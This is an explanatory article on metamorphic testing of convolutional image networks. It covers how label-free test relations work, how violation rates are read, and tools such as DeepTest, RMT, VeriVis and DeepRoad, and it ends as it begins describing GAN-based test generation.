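# Metamorphic testing of convolutional neural networks with images derived from existing ones

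## How can an image network be tested without knowing the right answer?

Metamorphic testing checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known in advance, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs agree or differ as they should. The tester can do this without needing to know the correct output. The method dates from 1998, and its first examples were ordinary programs such as route finders and equation solvers. By 2017 researchers were applying it to neural networks that steer cars from camera images.

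Metamorphic testing is now a standard tool. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, call it the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in the past two decades. One of the method's inventors co-wrote that review. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users.

### What the network computes

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this grid through a series of layers to produce an answer. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.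 A 5 × 5 filter over a colour image has 75 weights. The network uses the same 75 at every position, so the filter responds to an edge or a patch of texture wherever it appears in the image.

Each filter produces a new grid, and the filters of the next layer run over those grids, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers combine these responses into the output. A classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. A driving network may output a single steering angle. One of the steering networks tested in *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has three convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters and two with 3 × 3 filters, followed by five layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before.

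Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit the labels of a large set of example images. The code therefore contains no definition of a mug, for example, and a tester has no specification to check the program against. Testers usually measure the network's accuracy on labelled images that were not used in training, but that figure covers only the kinds of picture that somebody has collected and labelled.

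### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure for telling correct software behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or when using it takes too many resources. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They also cite Elaine Weyuker's term "non-testable programs" for programs that people write to find an answer and wouldn't need if they already knew it.

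Image classifiers are an unusual case because most photographs do have an oracle, a person who can look at them and say "mug". But Terragni argues that failures in language models can be sparse and subtle, so real confidence may require tests on millions of inputs, far more than anyone can pay people to label. Much the same is true for images. For some tasks, people also can't reliably judge the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of medical images, where it may be infeasible to judge whether a program has found every relevant pattern. For driving, *DeepTest* (2017) notes that a given view of the road usually has no single correct steering angle, since a car can safely tolerate small variations.

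### From the sine function to a mug

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced a way to test programs without knowing the right answer in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They complained that testers studied the test cases that revealed errors but wasted the "successful" ones, which revealed none. They proposed building new test cases from the successful ones, on the assumption that the program still has bugs.

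One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a graph. Unless the graph is trivial, a tester has no practical way to confirm that the path is the shortest. But the tester can ask for the path in the opposite direction, which must have the same length if the graph is undirected. The tester can also pick a point on the path and ask for the shortest paths from the start to that point and from that point to the end. Their lengths must add up to the length of the original path. Another example is a faulty equation solver. It returns the right solution, (0, 0, 1/3), to a system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into the equations doesn't expose the fault. When the tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that no solution exists.

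Later papers tend to introduce the idea with the sine function. Suppose a program computes sin(x) to many decimal places and the tester has no table to check it against, but knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. The tester runs the program at x = 2 and again at π − 2, which is about 1.1416. If the program returns 0.9093 and then 0.9051, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The tester learns less if the answers match, because a program that returned 0 for every input, or twice the sine, would also pass.

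Blurring a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, so a network that labels the original "mug" should give the blurred copy the same label. If it answers "bucket" instead, at least one of the two labels is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know what the photograph shows, so the same rule works for any photograph and any permitted strength of blur. The original photograph is called the source image, the blurred one is the follow-up image, and the blur is the transformation.

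To put this formally, let f be the network, so that f(x) is its output for image x. Let T(x, θ) be the transformation with parameter θ, for instance the radius of the blur, and let Θ be the set of permitted values of θ. A metamorphic relation is then the requirement that

for every source image x and every θ in Θ, the rule R holds between f(x) and f(T(x, θ)).

A violation is a pair of images, x and T(x, θ), for which R fails. For a classifier, R is usually equality of the two labels. Equality is too strict for a steering network, so Zhang and colleagues, who first write the relation that way, then accept any two angles that differ by no more than an error bound ε. *DeepTest* explains that a tight relation raises many false alarms and a permissive one misses many failures. R can also be asymmetric. If someone extends a medical image with an independent region, a detection program should still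 find everything it found before, and may find more.

The definition in general use is wider. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) allows any number of source inputs and follow-up inputs, and lets the follow-ups depend on the program's earlier outputs. Li and colleagues give the example of matrix multiplication, where A × B + A × C must equal A × (B + C), which has two source inputs and one follow-up. For an image network, one source and one follow-up are normally enough.

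The test depends heavily on the choice of Θ. If the mug is blurred so heavily that no label is right, the tester learns nothing about the network from a change of label. Metamorphic testing therefore reduces the oracle problem but doesn't remove it. Instead of judging each output, somebody must judge once how far the transformation can go before the expected output stops being correct. That judgement can be wrong. Terragni reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, after which his group examined 937 violations by hand and found that only around 62% were real faults. Many transformations of text, such as paraphrase, can accidentally change the meaning. A mild blur is probably safer than a paraphrase, but the figure gives some idea of how many false alarms a doubtful relation can produce.

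### What a violation rate counts

The relation detects some errors and misses others, as an invented example shows. A network classifies 950 of 1,000 labelled images correctly. The tester then adds fog to every image, light enough that each object stays recognisable, and runs the network again.

| Label before fog | Label after fog | Images | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 | No |
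| Right | Wrong | 100 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Yes |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 12 | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 30 | No |

The label changes for 100 + 8 + 12 = 120 images, so the violation rate is 12%. The number of correct images falls from 950 to 850 + 8 = 858, so accuracy drops by 9.2 percentage points. The two figures differ because the violations include the 8 images that the network gets right only in fog, which raise accuracy, and the 12 that move from one wrong label to another, which don't affect it.

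A tester without labels would see only that 120 pairs disagree and 880 agree. If the fog leaves the labels valid, each of the 120 contains at least one error. The 880 include the 30 images on which the network makes the same mistake with and without fog, and the tester cannot distinguish these from the other 850 by their outputs. For example, a network that calls every mug without a handle a bowl may still do so in fog. To expose that mistake, the tester needs a label or a different relation whose transformation changes the wrong answer.

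Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The fog relation is complete but unsound. We should expect this of any metamorphic relation, because it states a necessary property of a correct program, and necessary properties are seldom sufficient. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image "mug" has a violation rate of zero.

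For the same reason, a violation rate measures consistency and only indirectly robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define a robust model as one whose predictive performance stays within a permitted tolerance under a specified domain of changes. One score they describe divides accuracy on the changed images by accuracy on the clean ones (here 85.8 / 95, or about 0.90), which requires labels. When the tester has labels for the source images, it makes sense to report clean accuracy with the violation rate, since a low violation rate means little for a network that was often wrong to begin with.

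### Two meanings of "corner case"

Papers in this field often call the failures they find corner cases, but they use the term in different ways. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, notes that some authors use it for any erroneous behaviour and others for rare combinations of input conditions. The survey adopts the first sense and so counts input-output pairs that violate a metamorphic relation as corner cases. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) defines the error-based sense formally. An image is a corner case if the network's output differs from the true label after some perturbation no larger than a constant ε. This includes images close to the border between two classes and images that the network already gets wrong.

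By contrast, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an image and label whose probability under the training data is close to zero, regardless of how the network behaves. Fog and unusual lighting produce what the paper calls co-variate corner cases, in which the whole image looks unfamiliar but the kinds of object in it are familiar. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains foggy images, even if the network still handles them badly.

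The two senses give very different counts. If the network in the fog example had never seen fog in training, all 1,000 foggy images would be corner cases in the sense of rarity, but only the 142 that it labels wrongly would be corner cases in the sense of error. A derived corner case is an image made from an existing one that puts the network in an unusual condition and thereby makes it fail. By that definition, the example contains 100 derived corner cases, which are the images that the network labels correctly without fog and wrongly with it.

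The alternative is to collect corner cases in the field. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a system that screens video from a moving car's front camera for unusual situations. It predicts each frame from the previous ones and compares the prediction with what the camera recorded. The images it selects show real events recorded by a real camera. But someone has to wait for such an event and then label the image, and there is no second picture of the same moment without the unusual condition, such as fog. A derived corner case has that second picture, its source image, so the tester can attribute a failure to the transformation. It also inherits the source image's label.

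Nothing guarantees that the derived images occur in the real world, or occur often. Zhang and colleagues raised this problem with the images from *DeepTest*, which simulated rain by drawing lines over a dry scene. In real rain, the camera gets wet and the picture blurs. They argued that such images make it hard to tell whether an error comes from a flaw in the network or from an inadequate test.

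### Neighbouring methods

The technique closest to metamorphic testing is testing with adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make a network err. In the most studied form, the alteration must stay small by some numerical measure, for instance by changing no pixel value by more than ε. This is a metamorphic relation with T(x, θ) = x + θ and Θ the set of all sufficiently small changes, so the two kinds of test differ only in which changes they allow. Fog or a rotation changes many pixels by far more than the bound allows, while most of the finely tuned noise within the bound matches nothing that a camera would record. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* suggests that robustness to adversarial attack may be more a matter of security than of safety, and treats robustness to weather, noise and lighting as highly relevant to safety.

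Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C take a standard labelled test set and apply a fixed list of corruptions, including weather effects and noise, at graded severities. MNIST-C applies fifteen kinds of corruption to handwritten digits. The usual score is an error rate, often divided by that of AlexNet, an older network used as a common reference. Every network is tested on the same images, so the scores are easy to compare, but the images are not adapted to the network under test.

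Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, further object that such benchmarks treat each corruption as an indivisible unit. A lane detector might work in fog and with motion blur but fail when the two are combined. The distinction between these benchmarks and metamorphic testing is not sharp, though. Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations as metamorphic relations, but they score a network by the share of altered images it labels correctly. That share would be 85.8% in the fog example, and a tester cannot compute it without the correct labels.

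Differential testing also needs no labels. It runs several networks on one image and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It descends from what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, an independently written second version of a program. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks, using optimisation to alter an image until networks built for the same task disagree about it. Differential testing compares f₁(x) with f₂(x), whereas metamorphic testing compares f(x) with f(T(x, θ)). Both methods can miss errors. Differential testing misses a mistake that all the networks share, which is a real concern if they learned from the same data. It also needs more than one network, so, as Zhang and colleagues note, it cannot test a driving system in isolation.

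Model mutation alters the network and leaves the images alone. It is easy to confuse with metamorphic testing because papers on the latter often call a change to an image a "mutation" too. *DeepMutation*, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, changes a network's structure and parameters directly and runs the altered network on the original test data. This is mainly a way to judge the test set. If the damaged network scores as well as the intact one, the images were not a demanding test. The method can also identify individual weak points, because if a small change to the weights makes the network get an image wrong, it was probably close to failing on that image already.

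## Which changes to an image are used, and what should the output do?

To build a metamorphic relation, a tester chooses a transformation and decides whether and how the output should change. Early tools for image networks used a few standard image-processing operations. Each operation has a formula with one or two parameters, so a program can make thousands of follow-up images from one source image with very little computation.

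### Transformations with a formula

Pixel changes alter the values of pixels without moving the pixels. A program brightens an image by adding a constant β to every pixel value and raises the contrast by multiplying every value by a constant α. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels white or black.

Geometric changes move pixels without changing their values. Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight. The program computes each pixel's new position from its old coordinates (x, y). The table gives the formulas and the settings that *DeepTest* used on road scenes. In the formulas, p is the value of a pixel.

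| Change | Formula | Values in *DeepTest* |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | p becomes p + β | β from 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | p becomes αp | α from 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Averaging blur | p becomes the mean of a k × k block around it | k from 3 to 6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | p becomes 0 or 255 with a small probability | Not used |
| Translation | (x, y) moves to (x + t, y + u) | 10 to 100 pixels in each direction |
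| Scaling | (x, y) moves to (sx, sy) | s from 1.5 to 6 |
| Shear | (x, y) moves to (x + sy, y) | s from −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Rotation | (x, y) moves to (x cos q − y sin q, x sin q + y cos q) | q from 3° to 30° |

Weather is harder to describe with a formula. *DeepTest* layered several Adobe Photoshop filters to imitate fog and rain. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler method for fog, smoothing a ready-made fog mask and laying it over the image. The amount of smoothing controls the amount of fog.

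### Why people set the ranges by hand

The expected output is correct for only some parameter values, even though the formula accepts any value. Suppose a white truck has pixel values around 230 and the bright sky behind it has values around 245. If the program adds 10, the truck is still visible, at 240 against 255. If it adds 30, both reach the maximum of 255 and the truck disappears, so only the smaller change is a sensible test. *DeepTest* cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla's camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky.

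The limit depends on the picture and the task. Turning a mug upside down doesn't change its label, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, warn that strong shearing or translation can push the important parts of a picture out of the frame, and that a very weak transformation produces only trivial tests. No formula gives the limit, so people choose the ranges by judgement, and their choices differ widely. Pei and colleagues rotated images by at most 2 degrees in their main experiments, while *DeepTest* went up to 30. A scale factor of 6, the largest in *DeepTest*, leaves only 1/36 of the original scene in view if the frame keeps its size.

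### The repertoire in 2026

Testers can now choose from many more image changes, most of them borrowed from augmentation, the long-standing practice of adding altered copies of images to training sets. De Silva and colleagues reviewed 56 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and catalogued 50 augmentation techniques in ten categories.

Seven of the categories mostly work without a trained image generator:

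- geometric changes, such as rotation and flipping
- photometric changes, which cover brightness, contrast, colour and synthetic weather
- noise injection, in which the catalogue includes smooth elastic distortions
- selection, which crops, erases or shuffles parts of the image
- filtering, such as blurring and sharpening
- self-mixing, which pastes or overlays parts or altered copies of the same image
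- sample mixing, which combines several images

The other three are generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, which both use trained generators, and adversarial perturbations, which are small harmful changes found using the tested model's own gradients.

Not everything on this list makes a usable metamorphic relation. MixUp, a sample-mixing technique, blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. This works in training, where a network can learn from a label that is 70% mug and 30% dog, but in a test it is unclear which single label the network should give. Some generative techniques start from random noise, so there is no source image to compare with. Cropping and erasing can remove the object that the label names, and De Silva and colleagues recommend checking that the label still applies.

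They also tried the techniques on two image-retrieval models, Amazon Titan and OpenCLIP, using pictures from two public datasets and a security-camera company. Synthetic weather and SaSPA, which uses a diffusion model, caused the most failures while keeping the images reasonably realistic. This ranking is a useful starting point, but they tested each technique at only one strength, and a milder fog or a stronger blur could change the order. The ranking also may not carry over to CNNs, because the OpenCLIP model they tested is a vision transformer, which has a different design.

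### What the output should do

For a classifier, the usual rule is that the label stays the same. Pei and colleagues define a looser version, in which the top label for the follow-up image must be among the k labels that the network ranked highest for the source image. With k = 1, the top labels must match. A larger k can allow the top label to switch between two similar breeds of dog. For image retrieval, De Silva and colleagues similarly require a search with the altered picture to return images of the same category as a search with the original.

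For steering angles, the rule still limits how far the two outputs may differ. Pei and colleagues considered mirror images unrealistic and left them out of their driving tests. A mirrored road would also need a different rule, because a left bend becomes a right bend and the correct angle changes sign.

An object detector returns a list of objects with their positions. MetaOD, a tool by Wang and Su from 2020, pastes an extra object into a picture and requires the detector to report the same objects as before, apart from the new one. For example, if a dog is added to the pavement, the detector should still list a car at the edge of the road. Rehman and Izurieta (2025) report in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* that this method exposed errors on more than 38,000 images in several commercial detectors. The tester must place the new object where it doesn't cover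 an existing one, because the detector may be right to leave out a covered object.

A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road or pedestrian, and the result is called a mask. If the image moves, the mask should move with it. With S for the network, the rule is

S(T(x, θ)) = T(S(x), θ).

If the program shifts the image 10 pixels to the right, a pixel labelled "road" in column 50 of the original must have the same label in column 60 of the new image. The left-most 10 columns of the new image have no counterpart in the original, so the tester leaves them out of the comparison. The rule depends on the transformation. If the program only brightens the image, every pixel should keep its label.

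Another group of relations tests which part of the image the network relies on. Yongqiang Tian and colleagues proposed that a classifier's label should stay the same when only the background changes. They also proposed the reverse rule, that damaging the object should change the label or at least lower the network's confidence. If a network still labels an image "mug" with full confidence after the mug is removed, it was probably relying on the background. The reverse rule also detects a network that labels every image "mug", which no rule that only requires equal outputs can do. To apply these relations, the tester must know which pixels belong to the object.

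### Steering networks in fog and rain

*DeepTest* used the formulas in the table, along with its fog and rain filters, to test three networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. The task was to predict a steering angle from a car's front-camera images. Rambo, which came second, merges the outputs of three CNNs and uses the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur, which came third, uses a CNN to extract features from 100 frames and passes them to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single CNN.

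These networks make errors on ordinary images too, so *DeepTest* counts a failure only when the error is much larger than usual. A follow-up image i passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human-provided steering angle for the source image, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the follow-up image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ.

This check compares the network's output with a human label and not with its output on the source image, so it needs labelled images and, strictly speaking, isn't a metamorphic relation. It also allows larger errors from a less accurate network. *DeepTest* measures angles on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, and reports an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. With λ = 5, the setting used for its main results, Rambo's angle can differ from the label by √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, before the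 image counts as a failure. Epoch's can differ by nearly 18 degrees. If these figures are correct, the failures are large errors, and many smaller errors that might still matter on a road are not counted.

A second rule deals with transformations that change the correct answer. After a rotation by 30 degrees, for example, the correct steering angle isn't obvious. *DeepTest* therefore keeps a simple transformation, at a given parameter value, only if the network's mean squared error on the transformed images is within ε of its error on the originals. This removes many doubtful tests, but it may also remove good ones, because the rule can't distinguish a bad transformation from a widespread weakness in the network. If a network handled every slightly darker image badly, its average error would rise and the rule would discard those images as invalid.

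*DeepTest* also combines transformations. Its greedy search works as follows:

1. Take an image from the stack, which at first holds the source images.
2. Choose two transformations with random parameter values and apply both.
3. If the result increases neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test image has activated, keep it and put it on the stack as a starting point for further changes. Put its two transformations in a queue, so that the search tries them again on the current image.
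4. Otherwise, count a failed attempt, and move to the next image after too many of them.

From 100 source images, the search produced 254 follow-up images for the CNN part of Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. It looks for new activity inside the network rather than directly for failures. Each image it keeps becomes a new starting point, so changes can accumulate.

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, *DeepTest* counted 6,339 failures.

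| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Greedy combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Almost two thirds of the total failures come from Rambo in one kind of fog, so the total mostly reflects how Rambo reacts to a particular set of Photoshop filters. Rain caused few failures in Rambo but most of Chauffeur's, so a test with only one kind of weather would have ranked the networks very differently.

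The count also depends heavily on the thresholds. With ε at 0.03, the number of failures from simple changes falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Comparing such counts between papers makes little sense unless the tolerances match.

The *DeepTest* team checked the reported failures by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was higher for the simple changes (27 of 330) and the greedy combinations (46 of 820) than for fog (34 of 4,448). These rates are low, but the team was judging its own tool and describes the check as subjective and approximate.

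The team retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the foggy and rainy images, and tested it on the rest. The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On unaltered images it fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. But the training and test images came from the same recording and the same filters, so this is weak evidence that retraining helps in real fog.

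### Relations written as traffic rules

In *DeepTest*, the car should steer roughly as before after every transformation. However, many of the most important situations on a road call for a change in behaviour. When a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down, but a rule that requires the same output would count that as a failure.

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool for expressing such cases. The tester writes an if-then rule in English, for example that if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%. The relation is then v(T(x)) ≤ 0.7 · v(x), where v is the network's predicted speed.

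To turn the sentence into a test, RMT splits it into its "if" and "then" parts, labels each word's part of speech and works out the grammatical links between the words. It then matches the words against a prepared list of things that can occur in a driving scene. From the "if" part it gets the object to change, the kind of change and its parameters, and from the "then" part the expected behaviour. An image generator makes the new picture, and RMT compares the network's predictions for the original and new pictures. The generators can add or remove objects or translate a whole scene into different conditions, which the formulas in the table can't do.

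The rules can come from drivers' handbooks. Deng and colleagues quote German advice to drive more slowly at night, and an Australian rule to slow down when pedestrians are close to the road. Handbooks are an attractive source of relations because somebody has already agreed that their rules are correct. But they don't specify how much to slow down, so the tester has to choose a figure such as 30%. A network that slowed by 25% would then violate the relation without necessarily being dangerous. Deng and colleagues also say that the format may not be able to describe complicated scenes such as collisions between several vehicles.

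RMT tested three driving networks, which predict either steering angle or speed, with seven rules. It generated 3,846 follow-up images from 942 road images and found 2,184, 1,314 and 941 violations in the three networks, equal to 57%, 34% and 24% of the number of generated images. Either the networks were poor at following traffic rules, or many of the tests were unfair.

Deng and colleagues recruited 64 drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to assess whether the generated images looked authentic and whether the predictions that RMT had flagged were really wrong. The drivers considered most of the flagged predictions to be meaningful violations. Their judgments are better evidence than a count of flagged predictions alone or a check by the tool's own developers. However, a substantial minority of the flagged predictions could still be false alarms, and people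 looking at still pictures may judge a speed differently from people at the wheel.

### Checking every value in a range

*DeepTest* tried ten settings of each simple transformation, so it could miss a network that passes at brightness changes of 20 and 30 but fails at 27. Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis to catch such failures by testing every value in a range. This is possible even for rotation, where the angle can be any fraction of a degree, because pixel positions are whole numbers and pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. After rounding, many slightly different rotations produce exactly the same image, and the tester needs to check only one of them.

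Brightness is the simplest change. Once the program rounds the pixel values, adding 17.2 to every pixel gives the same picture as adding 17. The whole numbers from −255 to 255 therefore cover every possible brightness change.

When an image is rotated, each pixel moves along a circle around the image's centre. Its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels. VeriVis calculates the angles of these crossings for all pixels and sorts them into one list. All angles between two neighbouring values on the list produce the same image. Pei and colleagues call the values on such a list critical parameter values. The table shows how many there are for a 224 × 224 image, and how long VeriVis took per image to test VGG-19, a well-known CNN classifier, on a laptop.

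| Transformation | Range | Critical values (maximum) | Growth with number of pixels n | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | None | 5 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | n | 9 |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | None | 225 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | n² | 715 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | n³ | 1,864 |

If the network passes at every critical value, this proves that no setting in the range makes it fail on that image. Because the proof doesn't require access to the network's weights, VeriVis can test commercial services over the internet. Each query cost $0.001, so Pei and colleagues tried only the cheaper transformations on these services.

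The tests covered fifteen systems: six classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), five commercial image-recognition services and four steering networks. All failed thousands of tests. On average over ten images, VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, changed its label at about 39 of the 200 brightness settings. Across the tests, an average of only 31.7% of images produced no violation.

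Pei and colleagues ran MobileNet, a small classifier, on 100,000 images. It labeled 70.7% of them correctly. Only 32.8% of the images kept their label under all three reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and both), and only 28.5% kept it at every setting of a median blur. Some of these images may have kept a wrong label, so the share labeled both correctly and consistently could be lower. The reflection result matters less in practice, however, because classifiers are rarely given upside-down photographs.

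The failures also show why a few samples may not be enough. With an averaging blur, MobileNet tended to fail at every block size above a certain threshold, so a tester could have found the problem with one strong blur. But its failures under brightness changes followed no obvious pattern. In a comparison by Pei and colleagues, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search. That ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of the exhaustive method because it counts every failing setting, while a developer may need only one or two failures per image to learn that brightness is a problem.

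The guarantee covers only one image and one range of one transformation. Combining transformations is the main difficulty, because the numbers of critical values multiply. Nine sizes of blur, 200 brightness settings and 400 translations make 720,000 images for each source image. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image that VGG-19 needed, testing them all would take a little over an hour. Adding the 95,496 rotations would raise this to about 13 years.

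### Relations that test the training code

In the tests described so far, the tester changes only the input to a trained network. A violation may then come from training data that was too narrow, an unsuitable network design, or a bug in the training program. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, argue that developers tend to blame the data and collect more of it, which wastes effort if the cause is a bug.

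One way to look for bugs is to change the training images as well as the test images, retrain the network and compare the results. One metamorphic relation swaps the red, green and blue channels in every image. The first convolutional layer multiplies each channel by its own weights and adds up the products, so the sum stays the same if the weights change places along with the channels. A correct program should therefore learn about as well from the swapped images as from the originals. Another relation transposes all the images or rotates them by quarter turns, which keeps neighbouring pixels together.

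These relations don't test whether the original network can recognise an object in strange colours. A network trained only on ordinary photographs might fail completely on a picture with red and blue exchanged, even if its training program is correct. The images also don't need to look realistic, which avoids much of the trouble with hand-set ranges.

Dwarakanath and colleagues also use the code to derive relations for finished networks. Their test program, a ResNet image classifier, first subtracts the mean from each image and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying every pixel value by a positive constant k increases the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so k cancels out. Mathematically, the output must then be the same for any k, however large, so even a small deviation reveals a bug.

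Retraining starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give slightly different networks, and a difference between the original and the follow-up run may be due to chance. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random numbers in advance, but results still varied on graphics processors, which are normally used for training. They had to use ordinary processors instead, and cut the training set to about 5,000 images to bring a training run down to ten hours. Their 392 runs took 163 days of computing time.

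To measure how well the relations work, they planted bugs in the ResNet program and in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The relations caught 71% of the bugs overall, including all six in the support vector machine, which were all of one kind. The share caught in the ResNet program must therefore have been lower.

Rehman and Izurieta accepted the randomness and used statistics to deal with it. They tested two CNN programs that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with 5,216 training images and 624 test images. For their seven relations, they blurred the X-rays slightly, reflected them in two directions, added a small rectangle near the border, rotated them by 180 degrees, scattered dots over them or sharpened them. For each relation, they trained the network 30 times on the original images and 30 times on the changed ones, and compared the two groups of networks on each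 test image.

They compared the two groups in several ways. The simplest is a vote, which reports a violation if the groups favour different diagnoses. Another compares how often each diagnosis occurs. The most sensitive methods, a t-test and a permutation test, compare the probabilities that the networks assign. In one example, six networks trained on original images gave a diagnosis an average probability of 0.74, and six trained on changed images gave it 0.53. Both groups still favour the same diagnosis, so a vote would report no violation, but the difference is far too consistent to be chance. On one of the two programs, the individual relations caught between 0% and 57% of the planted bugs with the vote, and between 71% and 86% with the t-test.

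Together, the seven relations caught 85.71% of the usable planted bugs, or six out of seven in each program. Rehman and Izurieta had planted 103 bugs, but most crashed the program or were otherwise unusable, and only 14 remained. With so few, the true detection rate could easily be quite a bit lower or higher. They also used a significance level of 0.05, which produces a false alarm in about one comparison in twenty when nothing is wrong. A tester who compares hundreds of images under seven relations should expect some violations from a correct program, unless the test corrects for the number of comparisons.

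In each program, the bug that the tests missed made every trained network give the same diagnosis, with the same probabilities, for every X-ray. All seven relations require the results to stay the same, so these networks always satisfied them.

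## How are test images drawn from a learned space of images?

The formulas in the last section can brighten or rotate a photograph, but they can't put snow on a road or make a standing dog lie down. Since 2018, testers have made such changes with neural networks that learn from large collections of images. These networks turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The tester changes the code, and the network turns the new code into the follow-up image.

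### How a code becomes an image

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the idea with a handwritten "1". The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and choosing their values at random almost always gives noise. But if we treat the digit as a straight line, we can describe it with two numbers, its length and angle, and a moderate change to either gives another legible "1". Photographs need more numbers, and nobody knows in advance what each should stand for, so a network has to learn them from examples. The numbers that describe an image are its code, and the space of all possible codes is called the latent space.

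An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder E that turns an image x into a code z and a decoder G that turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both until G(E(x)) is close to x. Since the code has far fewer numbers than the image, it can hold only the main ways in which the training images differ. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so that points between the codes of known images usually decode to plausible images. Images decoded by a VAE tend to lose edges and fine texture.

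A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually gives sharper pictures. Its generator G draws an image from a random code, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training solves

min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E[…] means the average, over real images x in the first term and random codes z in the second. The discriminator's weights change to raise this sum, by rating real images high and generated ones low. The generator's weights change to lower it, by producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

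A GAN has no encoder, so a tester who wants to start from an existing photograph must first find its code, which is called GAN inversion. The usual method starts with a random code and adjusts it step by step until G(z) resembles the photograph.

Changing an image's code changes the content of the picture. Yuan and colleagues plotted photographs of Border Collies by the first two of the 120 numbers in their codes. Most of the dogs faced left when the first number was negative. Most stood when the second was negative and lay down when it was positive. The transformation is T(x, θ) = G(E(x) + θ), where E(x) is the code of image x, θ is the change to the code, and G turns the result back into an image. It produces much more varied images than a blur or a rotation does, but it is much harder to say which values of θ leave the label correct.

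### DeepRoad: one code for dry and snowy roads

Zhang and colleagues' DeepRoad was the first tool to use a GAN for metamorphic testing. Snow was a good first case because it changes the road and the trees beside it differently, and a single filter can't reproduce this.

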